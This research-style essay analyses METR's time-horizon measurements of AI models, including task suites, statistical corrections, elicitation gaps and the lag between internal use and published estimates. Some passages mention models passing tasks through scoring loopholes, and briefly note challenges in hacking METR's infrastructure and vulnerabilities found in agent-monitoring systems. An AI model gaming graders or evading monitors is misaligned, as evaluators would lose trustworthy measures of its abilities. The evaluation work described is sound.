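People then have to do the task. Suppose METR wants three successful attempts, half of all attempts succeed, and experts cost $100 an hour (all invented figures). If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a two-hour task needs 12 hours of work and costs $1,200. A 40-hour task needs 240 hours and costs $24,000. Thirty such tasks would cost $720,000 and take 7,200 hours, about three and a half years of work for one person. Several experts can work at the same time, but METR still has to find people with the right skills who are free for a full week. This helps explain why METR had measured times for so few of its long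 tasks. Estimating the times instead saves most of the money, but it makes the human times that define the horizon less certain.

Finding people who work without AI may also become harder. METR had a related problem in its separate research on how much AI speeds up software developers. Many of these developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so it is hard to tell how long any one task took. If experts get used to working this way, their unaided speed becomes harder to measure and less typical of how they work.

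The task also needs a program that can score the result. A large piece of software can meet its requirements in many ways, so a narrow test may reject good work and a loose one gives a model more chances to cheat. The task also has to stay secret, which rules out many real projects whose solutions are already public and limits how many outsiders can check it for mistakes.

### What TH2 adds

Like TH1.1, TH2 measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, but it includes much longer tasks. At least some of those times are estimates. According to press accounts, the exponential trend continues on the longer tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, and Astra is the only one of the newest models with a reported horizon.

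The update also covers tasks that require judgement, which METR included because judgement matters for automating AI research. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments and to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, the models scored arguments less well than people did.

The accounts of the evaluation designs are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. One possible explanation is that a design can narrowly meet METR's standard without being good enough to use. In all the accounts, models do worse on judgement-heavy work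 than on coding. The ratings suggest that models have improved at evaluation design, but a rise of one or two grades in a year can't be converted into a doubling time.

METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

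### A restored measure or a higher ceiling?

TH2 restores the measure for now, since METR can again estimate the horizon of a model that TH1.1 could only have placed above 16 hours. How long this lasts depends on the longest tasks that TH2 can measure reliably. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours at its release in September 2026 and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the best public model would reach different ceilings on these dates:

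| Ceiling of the suite | Months after Astra's release | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two work weeks) | 3.6 | December 2026 |
| 200 hours (five work weeks) | 8.4 | May 2027 |
| 500 hours (about three months of work) | 13.1 | October 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (about a year of work) | 20.3 | May 2028 |

METR adopted TH1.1 on 29 January 2026 and warned 99 days later that it had become unreliable for the strongest model. For about two-thirds of the 295 days between the arrival of TH1.1 and that of TH2, METR's chart gave no precise horizon for the best measured model. To avoid another gap like this, METR would have to start on the next suite well before models reach the limit of the current one.

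METR can't rely on measured human times indefinitely. A task of about 630 hours takes a person working 40 hours a week 3.6 months, and the best horizon more than doubles in the time an expert needs for anything longer. METR could divide such a project among several people, but a team's hours aren't equivalent to one person's because the members have to coordinate. It could also rely entirely on estimates, but the horizon would then depend on how well experts can guess the length of projects that nobody has timed.

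Changing suites makes the trend harder to follow. When METR moved to TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that already had a horizon. Of the others, some were no longer available, some needed major changes to their scaffold, and some had been far from the frontier. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% in that move, equal to 2.3 months of progress at the recent pace, although the model was the same. A similar shift between TH1.1 and TH2 could be mistaken for faster or slower progress unless METR runs enough of the same models on both suites.

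A doubling may also not mean the same thing on very long tasks. Fithian's finding that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes comes from 228 tasks, the same number as in TH1.1, so it may not hold for work that takes weeks. If there is another range where longer tasks are hardly harder, like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. Fithian therefore recommends reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite expands to longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues' post on the November update includes an appendix of such diagnostics, but its title warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

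## Better elicitation and later corrections

METR's estimate of a model's horizon can change after publication, even though the model stays the same. Testers may find a better way of running the model, so that it passes tasks it used to fail, which shows that the published figure was too low. METR may also change the tasks, the human completion times or the statistics, which alters the measure rather than the model's performance. These corrections have raised some estimates and lowered others, and have often been larger than the changes from better elicitation. For the models with the longest horizons, most corrections have lowered the estimate.

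### How a fixed model can score higher

Small gains in success rate add a lot to a horizon, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. On a curve through those two points, raising success by one percentage point on tasks near the 50% horizon lengthens that horizon by about 5%, which is a quarter of a month of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

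A better scaffold can supply those extra points, for example by letting the model run its own tests or by summarising earlier work when the model can't hold any more text. METR compared Vivaria and Inspect on the TH1 tasks using five models. GPT-4o and o3 did slightly better on Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do much better on Inspect, with a horizon of 164 minutes instead of 122, but the difference in its task scores was not statistically significant. The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 differed by 7% or less between the two systems. On the TH1.1 tasks, METR ran three models on both systems, and each model's two horizons were within three minutes of each other.

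This is close to a null result, but it compares only two general-purpose setups from the same evaluator, so it doesn't show how much a team could gain by spending months on a scaffold for one model.

Testers can also repair failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a crashed tool or a task that can't be completed as written. According to a participant in an online discussion of METR's results, GPT-5's time horizon could have been 161 minutes instead of 137 without such failures. That 18% gain equals about 0.8 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 1.6 months at the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper.

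A larger token budget helps if the model would otherwise run out before it finishes. Suppose a model hits its limit in a tenth of its runs on tasks near its horizon and would have completed half of those runs with more tokens. The larger budget would raise its success rate on those tasks from 50% to 55%. With GPT-5's curve, that would make its horizon 1.28 times as long, equivalent to 1.3 months of frontier progress. But a model that is stuck gains nothing from more tokens. Even with up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gains in METR's training-speed test.

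Several attempts can help much more, provided someone can pick out the successful one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, a single attempt at a random task succeeds roughly 50% of the time. With six attempts, it passes almost all of the mixed tasks at least once, which raises its overall success rate to about 66%. On GPT-5's curve, this makes the horizon 2.3 times as long, equivalent to a little over four months of progress. Six attempts would have produced a success rate of 98% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, but extra attempts can't help with the third of tasks that the model always fails.

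This estimate assumes perfect selection. A model that can't tell its good solutions from its bad ones gains nothing from five additional attempts. Selection is easiest when the result shows which attempt worked, as when an agent breaks into a computer system. A scaffold that runs several attempts and submits the best one therefore helps most with dangerous tasks where a single success is enough.

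Light further training can teach a model to use a particular tool or to keep going after a setback. It costs far less than training a new model, but it makes it harder to say whether the model being measured is still the same one. A few hundred examples reveal an existing ability if they teach the model to use a command it already understands, but they add a new ability if they teach it to solve a new class of problem. Outside evaluators often can't do this training because they lack access to the model's weights. The developer can do it at any time, so its staff may see abilities that a horizon measured from outside misses.

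### What changed between TH1 and TH1.1

GPT-5's horizon rose from about 137 minutes to 214 when METR moved to TH1.1, but better elicitation explains little of this. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new task suite and random noise, with a small share from the new software. Four models have estimates for each stage of the move, so the two changes can be separated:

| Model | TH1 on Vivaria (minutes) | TH1 on Inspect | TH1.1 on Inspect | Change with the software | Change with the tasks |
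|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5 | −35% | −17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 57 | +5% | −3% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 119 | −17% | +53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 | −7% | +19% |

Every step includes some noise, but the change in tasks caused all of the rise in o3's estimated horizon, since the new software lowered it. GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3, and its estimate rose by a similar proportion when the tasks changed, probably for the same reason.

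METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. It also rewrote the definitions of 40 tasks and changed the human times of 26, with 13 tasks in both groups. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, scoring mistakes or loopholes that let a model pass by cheating. Fixing a faulty task is partly like elicitation, because a model may pass once the instructions make sense. Closing a loophole can make a model fail a task it previously passed by cheating. Changing a task's human time changes the horizon even though the results of the runs stay the same.

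The larger suite also made the estimates more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

The regularisation penalty that METR corrected in March 2026 grew with the square of the slope β, so it made every fitted curve too shallow. For a strong model, this lengthens the 50% horizon. Suppose a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks and few tasks are long enough to show where it starts to fail. The curve reaches 50% at about 14 hours if β is 0.5 per doubling of task length, but at about 22 hours if β is 0.4.

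Correcting the mistake lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12, a difference equal to one month of progress. For weak models, the mistake tended to shorten the horizon, because most tasks are too long for them and a shallow curve fitted to their few successes falls to 50% at a shorter task length. The mistake therefore exaggerated both the latest horizons and their growth over time.

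Correcting the penalty didn't remove every source of shallow curves. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures strongly affect METR's fitted curve. METR tested this in March 2026 by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the curve could drop more steeply at the long end. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

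METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the same data. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5, and for recent models the reasonable alternatives lowered the figure by up to 35%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's success on it from the rest. A curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours, 30% below the published figure. Fithian, who let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, also reports horizon estimates that predict held-out results better than METR's, although METR's curve is simple to explain.

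METR (2026) explained in a January note that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, so a model that gets better at tasks it passes only a fifth of the time can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR had added the 80% figure mainly as a robustness check. Alternative curves as much as double the 80% horizon for recent models, which would widen the gap Naam found between benchmark horizons and success on real research tasks at the same 80% standard.

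### How much a few tasks can matter

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, so a model could have seen them in training. When METR left these tasks out, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, equivalent to 2.7 months of progress. Most recent models' 80% horizons also fell.

Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks reward gradual optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at.

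METR considers these scores legitimate, so 7 hours isn't a corrected horizon for Opus 4.6. But if METR had built its suite without RE-Bench, it would have published a figure near 7 hours, and that figure would have seemed correct. METR identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in each direction.

This also affects how fast AI seemed to be advancing in early 2026. Opus 4.6's published horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee wrote at the time that this apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks from 100% to roughly 20%, assuming GPT-5.2's horizon changed as little as most models' did.

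### How long the tasks really take people

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest only because someone worked slowly or guessed too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded times. A model that passes them then gets too much credit.

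METR tried two ways of measuring the effect. The simpler one was to count every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which shortened recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. The other was to add more random error to the human times, see how the horizons changed, and extrapolate back to a dataset with no error. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. The method is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes increased it by 150%. METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

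Another bias makes horizons too short, because METR averages only the times of people who finish a task. If one person finishes in four hours and two others give up, the task counts as four hours long, though most experts would evidently need longer. When ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR's March analysis didn't include this correction, so it could show the upward bias in the long tasks but not this downward one.

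Nathan Witkin's critique of the chart in Transformer objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. That is a good reason to doubt the absolute values, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. If these people work faster than a typical expert, the tasks are longer than METR thinks and the published horizons are too short. If they work slower, for instance because the code is new to them, the horizons are too long. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 suggests how large the error could be, though nobody has found one that large. METR estimates a similar factor, about 2.2, for the ordinary spread between people.

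### Why the doubling time is steadier

ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10%, even where horizons changed by a factor of 2.3, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%.

Errors that affect only the newest models distort the trend more. In METR's analysis, noise in the human times made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. GPT-5's horizon was about 3 hours and that of Opus 4.6, released six months later, was 12, so the horizon doubled every three months. If the correct figure for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, it doubled every 4.4 months. Two models are too few for a trend, and a line through many models would move much less, but errors in the latest estimates can mislead someone looking for a recent change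 of pace.

ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could change the doubling time, but outsiders can't test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

Even an accurate past doubling time doesn't determine future growth. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth models to the TH1.1 data. The models fit the past equally well but produce very different forecasts. A steady doubling time is only one possibility, so the months of warning calculated from it are less certain than the small variation in ErnestScribbler's results might suggest.

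### Is the published figure biased low?

Some of the adjustments for Opus 4.6 can be combined, though only roughly:

| Adjustment | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published after the March fix | 12.0 hours |
| One slope shared by all models, and human times corrected for noise | 7.9 hours |
| Failed human attempts taken into account | 10.0 to 11.5 hours |
| Setup failures repaired, with the same gain as for GPT-5 | 11.8 to 13.6 hours |

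The result is almost the same as the published figure. This is partly luck, since the adjustments come from separate analyses and may overlap, and the gain from repairs comes from a different model. On the private tasks alone, the same adjustments give 8.4 to 9.7 hours. Still, the calculation shows that the known errors are large, that some raise the estimate while others lower it, and that their net effect is unclear.

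*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's chart understates progress for a different reason. METR requires the same success rate at every task length, although people also fail more often on long tasks. The post instead compares the model's reliability with that of people on tasks of the same length, and finds faster growth. It accepts that horizons depend heavily on the human data, but a stronger human baseline only moves its estimated date for human-level performance from early 2026 to late 2026. That date looks too early, because in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed at about two-thirds of the research tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. The argument about fixed success rates may still be right, but it is about what the chart should measure rather than whether METR's 50% horizons are accurate.

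The published horizon is an uncertain estimate of how a model does in a single run with METR's setup, but it is not clearly too low. It does tend to be low as an estimate of the true frontier, which assumes good elicitation, by an amount that depends on what the user can do. Better scaffolds and repairs seem to lengthen the horizon by at most about 20% for recent models, which is no more than one month of progress. Someone who can make many attempts and recognise the one that worked might get closer to the factor of 2.3 estimated for GPT-5.

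## How many months the lags take together

At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, someone who extrapolates carefully from METR's chart probably overestimates the remaining warning by about three months. Someone who counts from the day METR publishes overestimates it by about four. With the worst input for every lag, these overestimates rise to about 10 and 13 months, but no known model has combined all of those inputs.

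### One model from first use to published horizon

Claude Mythos Preview has the most complete public record of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives 24 February as the date staff first got an early version. Signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before widespread internal use, to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's own systems.

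| Date in 2026 | Event | What outsiders could know | Days since first use | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff get an early version | Claude Opus 4.6 is the best measured model | 0 | 0 |
| March | METR tests an early version | METR corrects the Opus 4.6 horizon to 12 hours | 5 to 35 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | Benchmark and index scores, but no METR horizon | 42 | 0.38 |
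| 8 May | METR publishes a horizon | At least 16 hours | 73 | 0.67 |

The true frontier would normally grow by a factor of 1.59 in those 73 days, or 2.4 months. If doubling took seven months, it would grow by only 0.34 doublings in that time. Someone who extrapolates carefully from METR's chart is behind by only the first 42 days, because the chart dates the model to its announcement. Those 42 days end at the announcement rather than at a general release because Anthropic gave access only to selected partners for defensive security work.

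As of 24 February, METR had last updated its chart only four days earlier, when it added Opus 4.6. Anthropic's risk report, apparently published on the 24th, discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6. METR learned more in March, but its policy is to wait until a model is public. On 2 April, Lee still described Opus 4.6 as the model at the top of the chart, by which time Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger one for five weeks.

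Outsiders could learn a great deal from the announcement. Anthropic had fitted trends to its capabilities index, AECI, placing a change of pace at different models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outsider's analysis of the system card, reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change came at Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of 1.86. If it came at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The factors differ so much because Mythos was almost the only evidence for either change. The lower one is still very close to the 1.9 that METR published seven months later with data from inside the company.

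Turning these scores into a task horizon was much harder. The analysis multiplies the two months between the models by 4.28 to get 8.6 months of normal progress. At three months per doubling, that is 2.86 doublings, which would raise the horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. But the analysis also reads a gain of about 8 points off Anthropic's graph. A gain that size used to take about six months, or two doublings, which would give a horizon of 48 hours.

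Mythos also completed two of Anthropic's three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. In the analysis, this result is the basis for a horizon of probably over 40 hours, but three tasks are too few to support that conclusion. With the slope from the invented example at the start (β = 0.62), a model with a 16-hour horizon has a 31% chance of completing a 40-hour task, so it would complete at least two of three about 22% of the time if the results are independent.

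METR's 8 May figure of "at least 16 hours" didn't settle the matter either. It looked like ordinary progress, since extending the trend from Opus 4.6 gives 17.6 hours for 7 April. If the horizon was really 48 hours, the trend wouldn't have reached it until mid-September, six and a half months after staff began using the model. The internal lead explains 1.4 of those months. The other five would come from the jump in ability, which no correction for lag could have predicted. However, the 48-hour figure comes from a rough conversion, and the version staff got in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced.

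### Three sums

The cases below apply the earlier formula to a rise from a published horizon of 16 hours to a threshold of 160 hours. The apparent warning is 12.0 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 23.3 months if it doubles every seven months.

In the short case, staff use the model for two weeks, and METR tests it before release and publishes its horizon on release day. In the middle case, staff use the model for two months, better elicitation would lengthen its horizon by 20%, and METR publishes after the recent median delay of 34 days. In the long case, staff use the model for six months, there is an elicitation gap of 2.3, and METR publishes after 77 days. Entries are in months and were rounded before adding.

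| Case | Internal lead | Elicitation gap | Lost by a careful extrapolator | Publication delay | Lost when counting from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.5 (factor 1.1) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 0.9 (factor 1.2) | 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 + 1.1 = 4.0 |
| Long | 6.0 | 4.3 (factor 2.3) | 6.0 + 4.3 = 10.3 | 2.5 | 10.3 + 2.5 = 12.8 |
| Middle, doubling every 7 months | 2.0 | 1.8 (factor 1.2) | 2.0 + 1.8 = 3.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 + 1.1 = 4.9 |

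Publication delay has its own column because it doesn't shorten the warning for careful extrapolators, who start from the release date. They have 11.0 of the 12.0 months of apparent warning left in the short case, 9.1 in the middle case and 1.7 in the long case. In the long case, a developer's staff would already have had a 160-hour model for more than three weeks when METR published its figure, so an observer who counts 12 months from publication would be too late.

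Slower progress makes the middle total larger in months but less serious. At seven months per doubling, the lags take 3.8 of the 23.3 months of apparent warning, or 16%, compared with 24% at the recent pace. The true frontier is also closer to the published figure. When the newest model in METR's results has a 16-hour horizon at release, the best internal model has a well-elicited horizon of about 23 hours at the slower pace and 28 hours at the faster one. In the long case, its horizon is 116 hours.

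The same calculation for Mythos gives a total between the short and middle cases. Its lead of 1.4 months and an assumed elicitation gap of 1.2 give a lag of 2.3 months, or 3.3 counting from publication. The middle case's total of 2.9 months is close to Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5, though his estimate was of the value of all private information at a company.

These totals apply to thresholds on METR's scale. Naam presents evidence that horizons overstate performance on real work, so forecasts that use a different scale may need to add time.

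### Which inputs are measured

| Input | Short case | Middle case | Long case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal lead | Assumed, just above the shortest known minimums of 11 and 12 days | Assumed, the midpoint of one to three months | Documented for GPT-4, assumed for current models |
| Elicitation gap | Assumed | Rounded up from an 18% gain estimated for GPT-5 | Calculated for GPT-5 from six attempts and perfect selection |
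| Publication delay | Measured for GPT-5 | Measured, the median of eight models | Measured for Gemini 3 Pro |

The publication delay is the best-measured input and the one careful readers can correct for. Nobody has made a long, dedicated effort to measure the elicitation gap of a current frontier model. The doubling time of 3.6 months is also provisional.

If the assumed inputs vary within reasonable ranges, with an internal lead of one to three months and an elicitation gap of 1.0 to 1.5, the loss for a careful extrapolator is between 1.0 and 5.1 months. The measured delay is also less certain than it looks. With the 55-day median that includes models still waiting in September, the middle total for someone who counts from publication would be 4.7 months.

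A six-month lead is long by recent standards, but Anthropic's Model 2 could reach it if staff began using the model soon after its training, which ended in July 2026, according to The Indian Express. If Anthropic never releases the model, six months is an arbitrary cutoff for measuring the lead.

### Why the worst values shouldn't simply be added

Some of the lags overlap. METR tested Mythos in March, while Anthropic's staff were already using it, and published the result 38 to 68 days later, on 8 May. Adding that period to the internal lead of 42 days gives 80 to 110 days, but only 73 days passed from the start of internal use to publication. To avoid counting days twice, the publication delay in the table starts at release rather than when METR gets access.

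An internal lead and an elicitation gap can also overlap, because a company's staff need time to learn how to get the most out of a new model. Suppose they need three months to find the methods behind the 2.3-fold gain in the long case. They then have the model's full ability for only three months before release instead of six, and the loss is 3.0 + 4.3 = 7.3 months rather than 10.3. The overlap is smaller if methods developed for the previous model still work on the new one.

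Lengthening one lag can shorten another. If a company holds a model back for several months, METR could have plenty of time to test it and could then publish on release day, as it did with GPT-5. If METR spends time on scaffolds and repairs, it publishes later, but the published horizon is less likely to be too low.

But the lags can also grow together. The more dangerous a model seems, the longer its developer may hold it back and the less access outsiders may get. The Decoder reports that METR had access to Mythos for only a short period, and the model was also too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. Concern about danger may therefore leave a strong model with a long delay before release, a late time-horizon estimate and poor elicitation.

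How often all three lags take their worst values at once depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose each lag takes its worst value for one model in ten. The worst values would then coincide for one model in a thousand if the lags are independent, and for one in ten if they always move together. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, but there are too few dated cases to estimate it.

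The long case combines GPT-4's six-month lead, Gemini 3 Pro's 77-day delay, and an estimated 2.3-fold gain for GPT-5, which had no publication delay. The long total is best used to stress-test plans that would fail if AI reached a threshold early.

### How forecasters allow for unreleased models

Whether a forecast needs a correction depends on what it predicts. For example, METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, predicted a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026. If her forecast is about published measurements, it needs no allowance for the internal lead, but it does need one for publication delay, since METR could hardly measure a model released in late December before the year ended.

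The AI Futures Project, by contrast, forecasts events that would happen inside a company. One is the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A company could reach that point with a model the public has never seen, so a forecast based on public models should subtract the internal lead from its predicted date.

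Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They list four reasons:

- They switched to METR's TH1.1 suite.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Eli Lifland).
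- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one.

None of these allows for unreleased models, although Mythos had been in internal use for 37 days when the update appeared on 2 April. But leaving them out mattered little for a milestone so far away. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was just over an hour, about 11 doublings short of a year of work. If the doubling time is constant, cutting it from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 16 months, and lowering the requirement from three years of work to one brings it forward by another six months. The middle case brings it forward by 2.9 months. The forecasters' own model lets growth speed up, so its dates move by different amounts, but the comparison shows why a forecaster might worry about the doubling time first.

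In August, the group reduced its reliance on task horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) object that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling and a rise from 2 to 3 as another.

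This measure largely removes the internal lead, because staff report on the models they use. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and outsiders have to wait for a company to publish the figures. The group also tried extrapolating from revenue, but revenue comes mainly from models customers can already use, so the internal lead remains.

### The November correction

METR's report on Anthropic gave forecasters information about unreleased models, and the AI Futures Project responded within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI assistance alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is roughly METR's overall factor of two with a fifth of the acceleration attributed to other causes. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up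 that large by November.

They now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods give a wide range of dates:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
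| Extrapolating research judgement at the recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first date is later if the model also has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because fewer of the remaining runs grow very fast.

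These forecasts and the three sums correct different errors, though in the same direction. The sums estimate how far the published frontier is behind the true one, while Lifland and colleagues mainly changed how fast they think the true frontier is moving. They write that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That figure is close to the middle totals, but it isn't an estimate of lag because it compares reality with a story written in 2025.

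In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November 2026, the end of 2028 was nearly 26 months away. Subtracting the middle-case lag of 2.9 months moves the date only to early October 2028, and even the long-case lag of 10.3 months moves it only to February 2028. Doubling the pace halves the remaining time and moves the date to December 2027. A change of pace can therefore account for the new forecasts, but the lags can't. This is only a rough check, because the earlier model already assumed some acceleration. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the same calculation gives dates from July 2027 to July 2028.

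The unreleased models account for only a small part of that change. According to Infobae, including them raised the estimate of Anthropic's growth from 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate, which would shorten a climb that takes 12 months at the lower rate by 1.3 months. This 1.7 covers all causes of the faster growth, unlike the AI Futures Project's 1.7, which covers only AI assistance. The newer models mattered more as evidence that the faster pace had lasted.

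A forecast based on inside data already accounts for much of the internal lead, but not for any elicitation gap. METR's data included models that Anthropic finished training in September or October, so subtracting another two months from a forecast based on that data would largely count that lead twice.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks that many of the people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because the companies had been describing the acceleration publicly. The system card of 7 April partly supports him, since it already contained the 1.86-fold estimate. But that estimate then rested on a single model, and Opus 4.7 fell back to the old trend nine days later.

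## Ways of shortening the lag or allowing for it

Evaluators working inside the companies can test models before release, but the public has usually waited two to four months for their findings. Company reports can come out sooner, though outsiders can't easily check them. Observers without inside access can allow for the lag by setting a lower threshold for action, or shorten it by estimating a new model's horizon from its scores on other tests.

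### Testing models inside the companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR used four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also collected information on how the companies' staff used agents. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on 19 May 2026, 64 days after the assessment period ended.

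This removed most of the internal lead for METR, but the public gained less. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best horizon grows 1.5-fold in 64 days, and Anthropic had announced Mythos six weeks before the report came out. Readers still got some evidence of abilities beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's chart.

METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than tests of one model at its public release. They also deal with lag better, because they can include models that are never released publicly. But if staff start using a stronger model the day after an assessment period ends, evaluators may not see it until the next one.

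METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report took longer to reach the public. The company's report covered models up to 15 July. On 5 November, 113 days later, METR published its view that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. At the recent pace, the best horizon doubles in that time. The dates of METR's work at Anthropic show where the days went:

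| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July to 12 August | 28 | METR's access had not yet begun |
| 12 August to 29 October | 78 | METR worked at Anthropic |
| 29 October to 5 November | 7 | METR and Anthropic prepared the results for publication |

Faster publication could have saved a week at most. The 78 days of work also produced METR's much larger assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so a quicker review would have been based on less evidence. But Anthropic had also finished Models 3 and 4 by the time METR published its verdict on the July models.

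A lighter review wasn't much faster. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the same report, and they published on 20 October, 97 days after the cut-off. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the previous risk report, from February, also came late. It concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR published it on 8 May, when Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos for 73 days.

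Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company on an ongoing basis, could save more time because they wouldn't have to arrange access for each new assessment. Anthropic promised to host them in September 2026. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes this as separate from METR's assessment, which had begun earlier. There was some precedent, as a METR staff member had already spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

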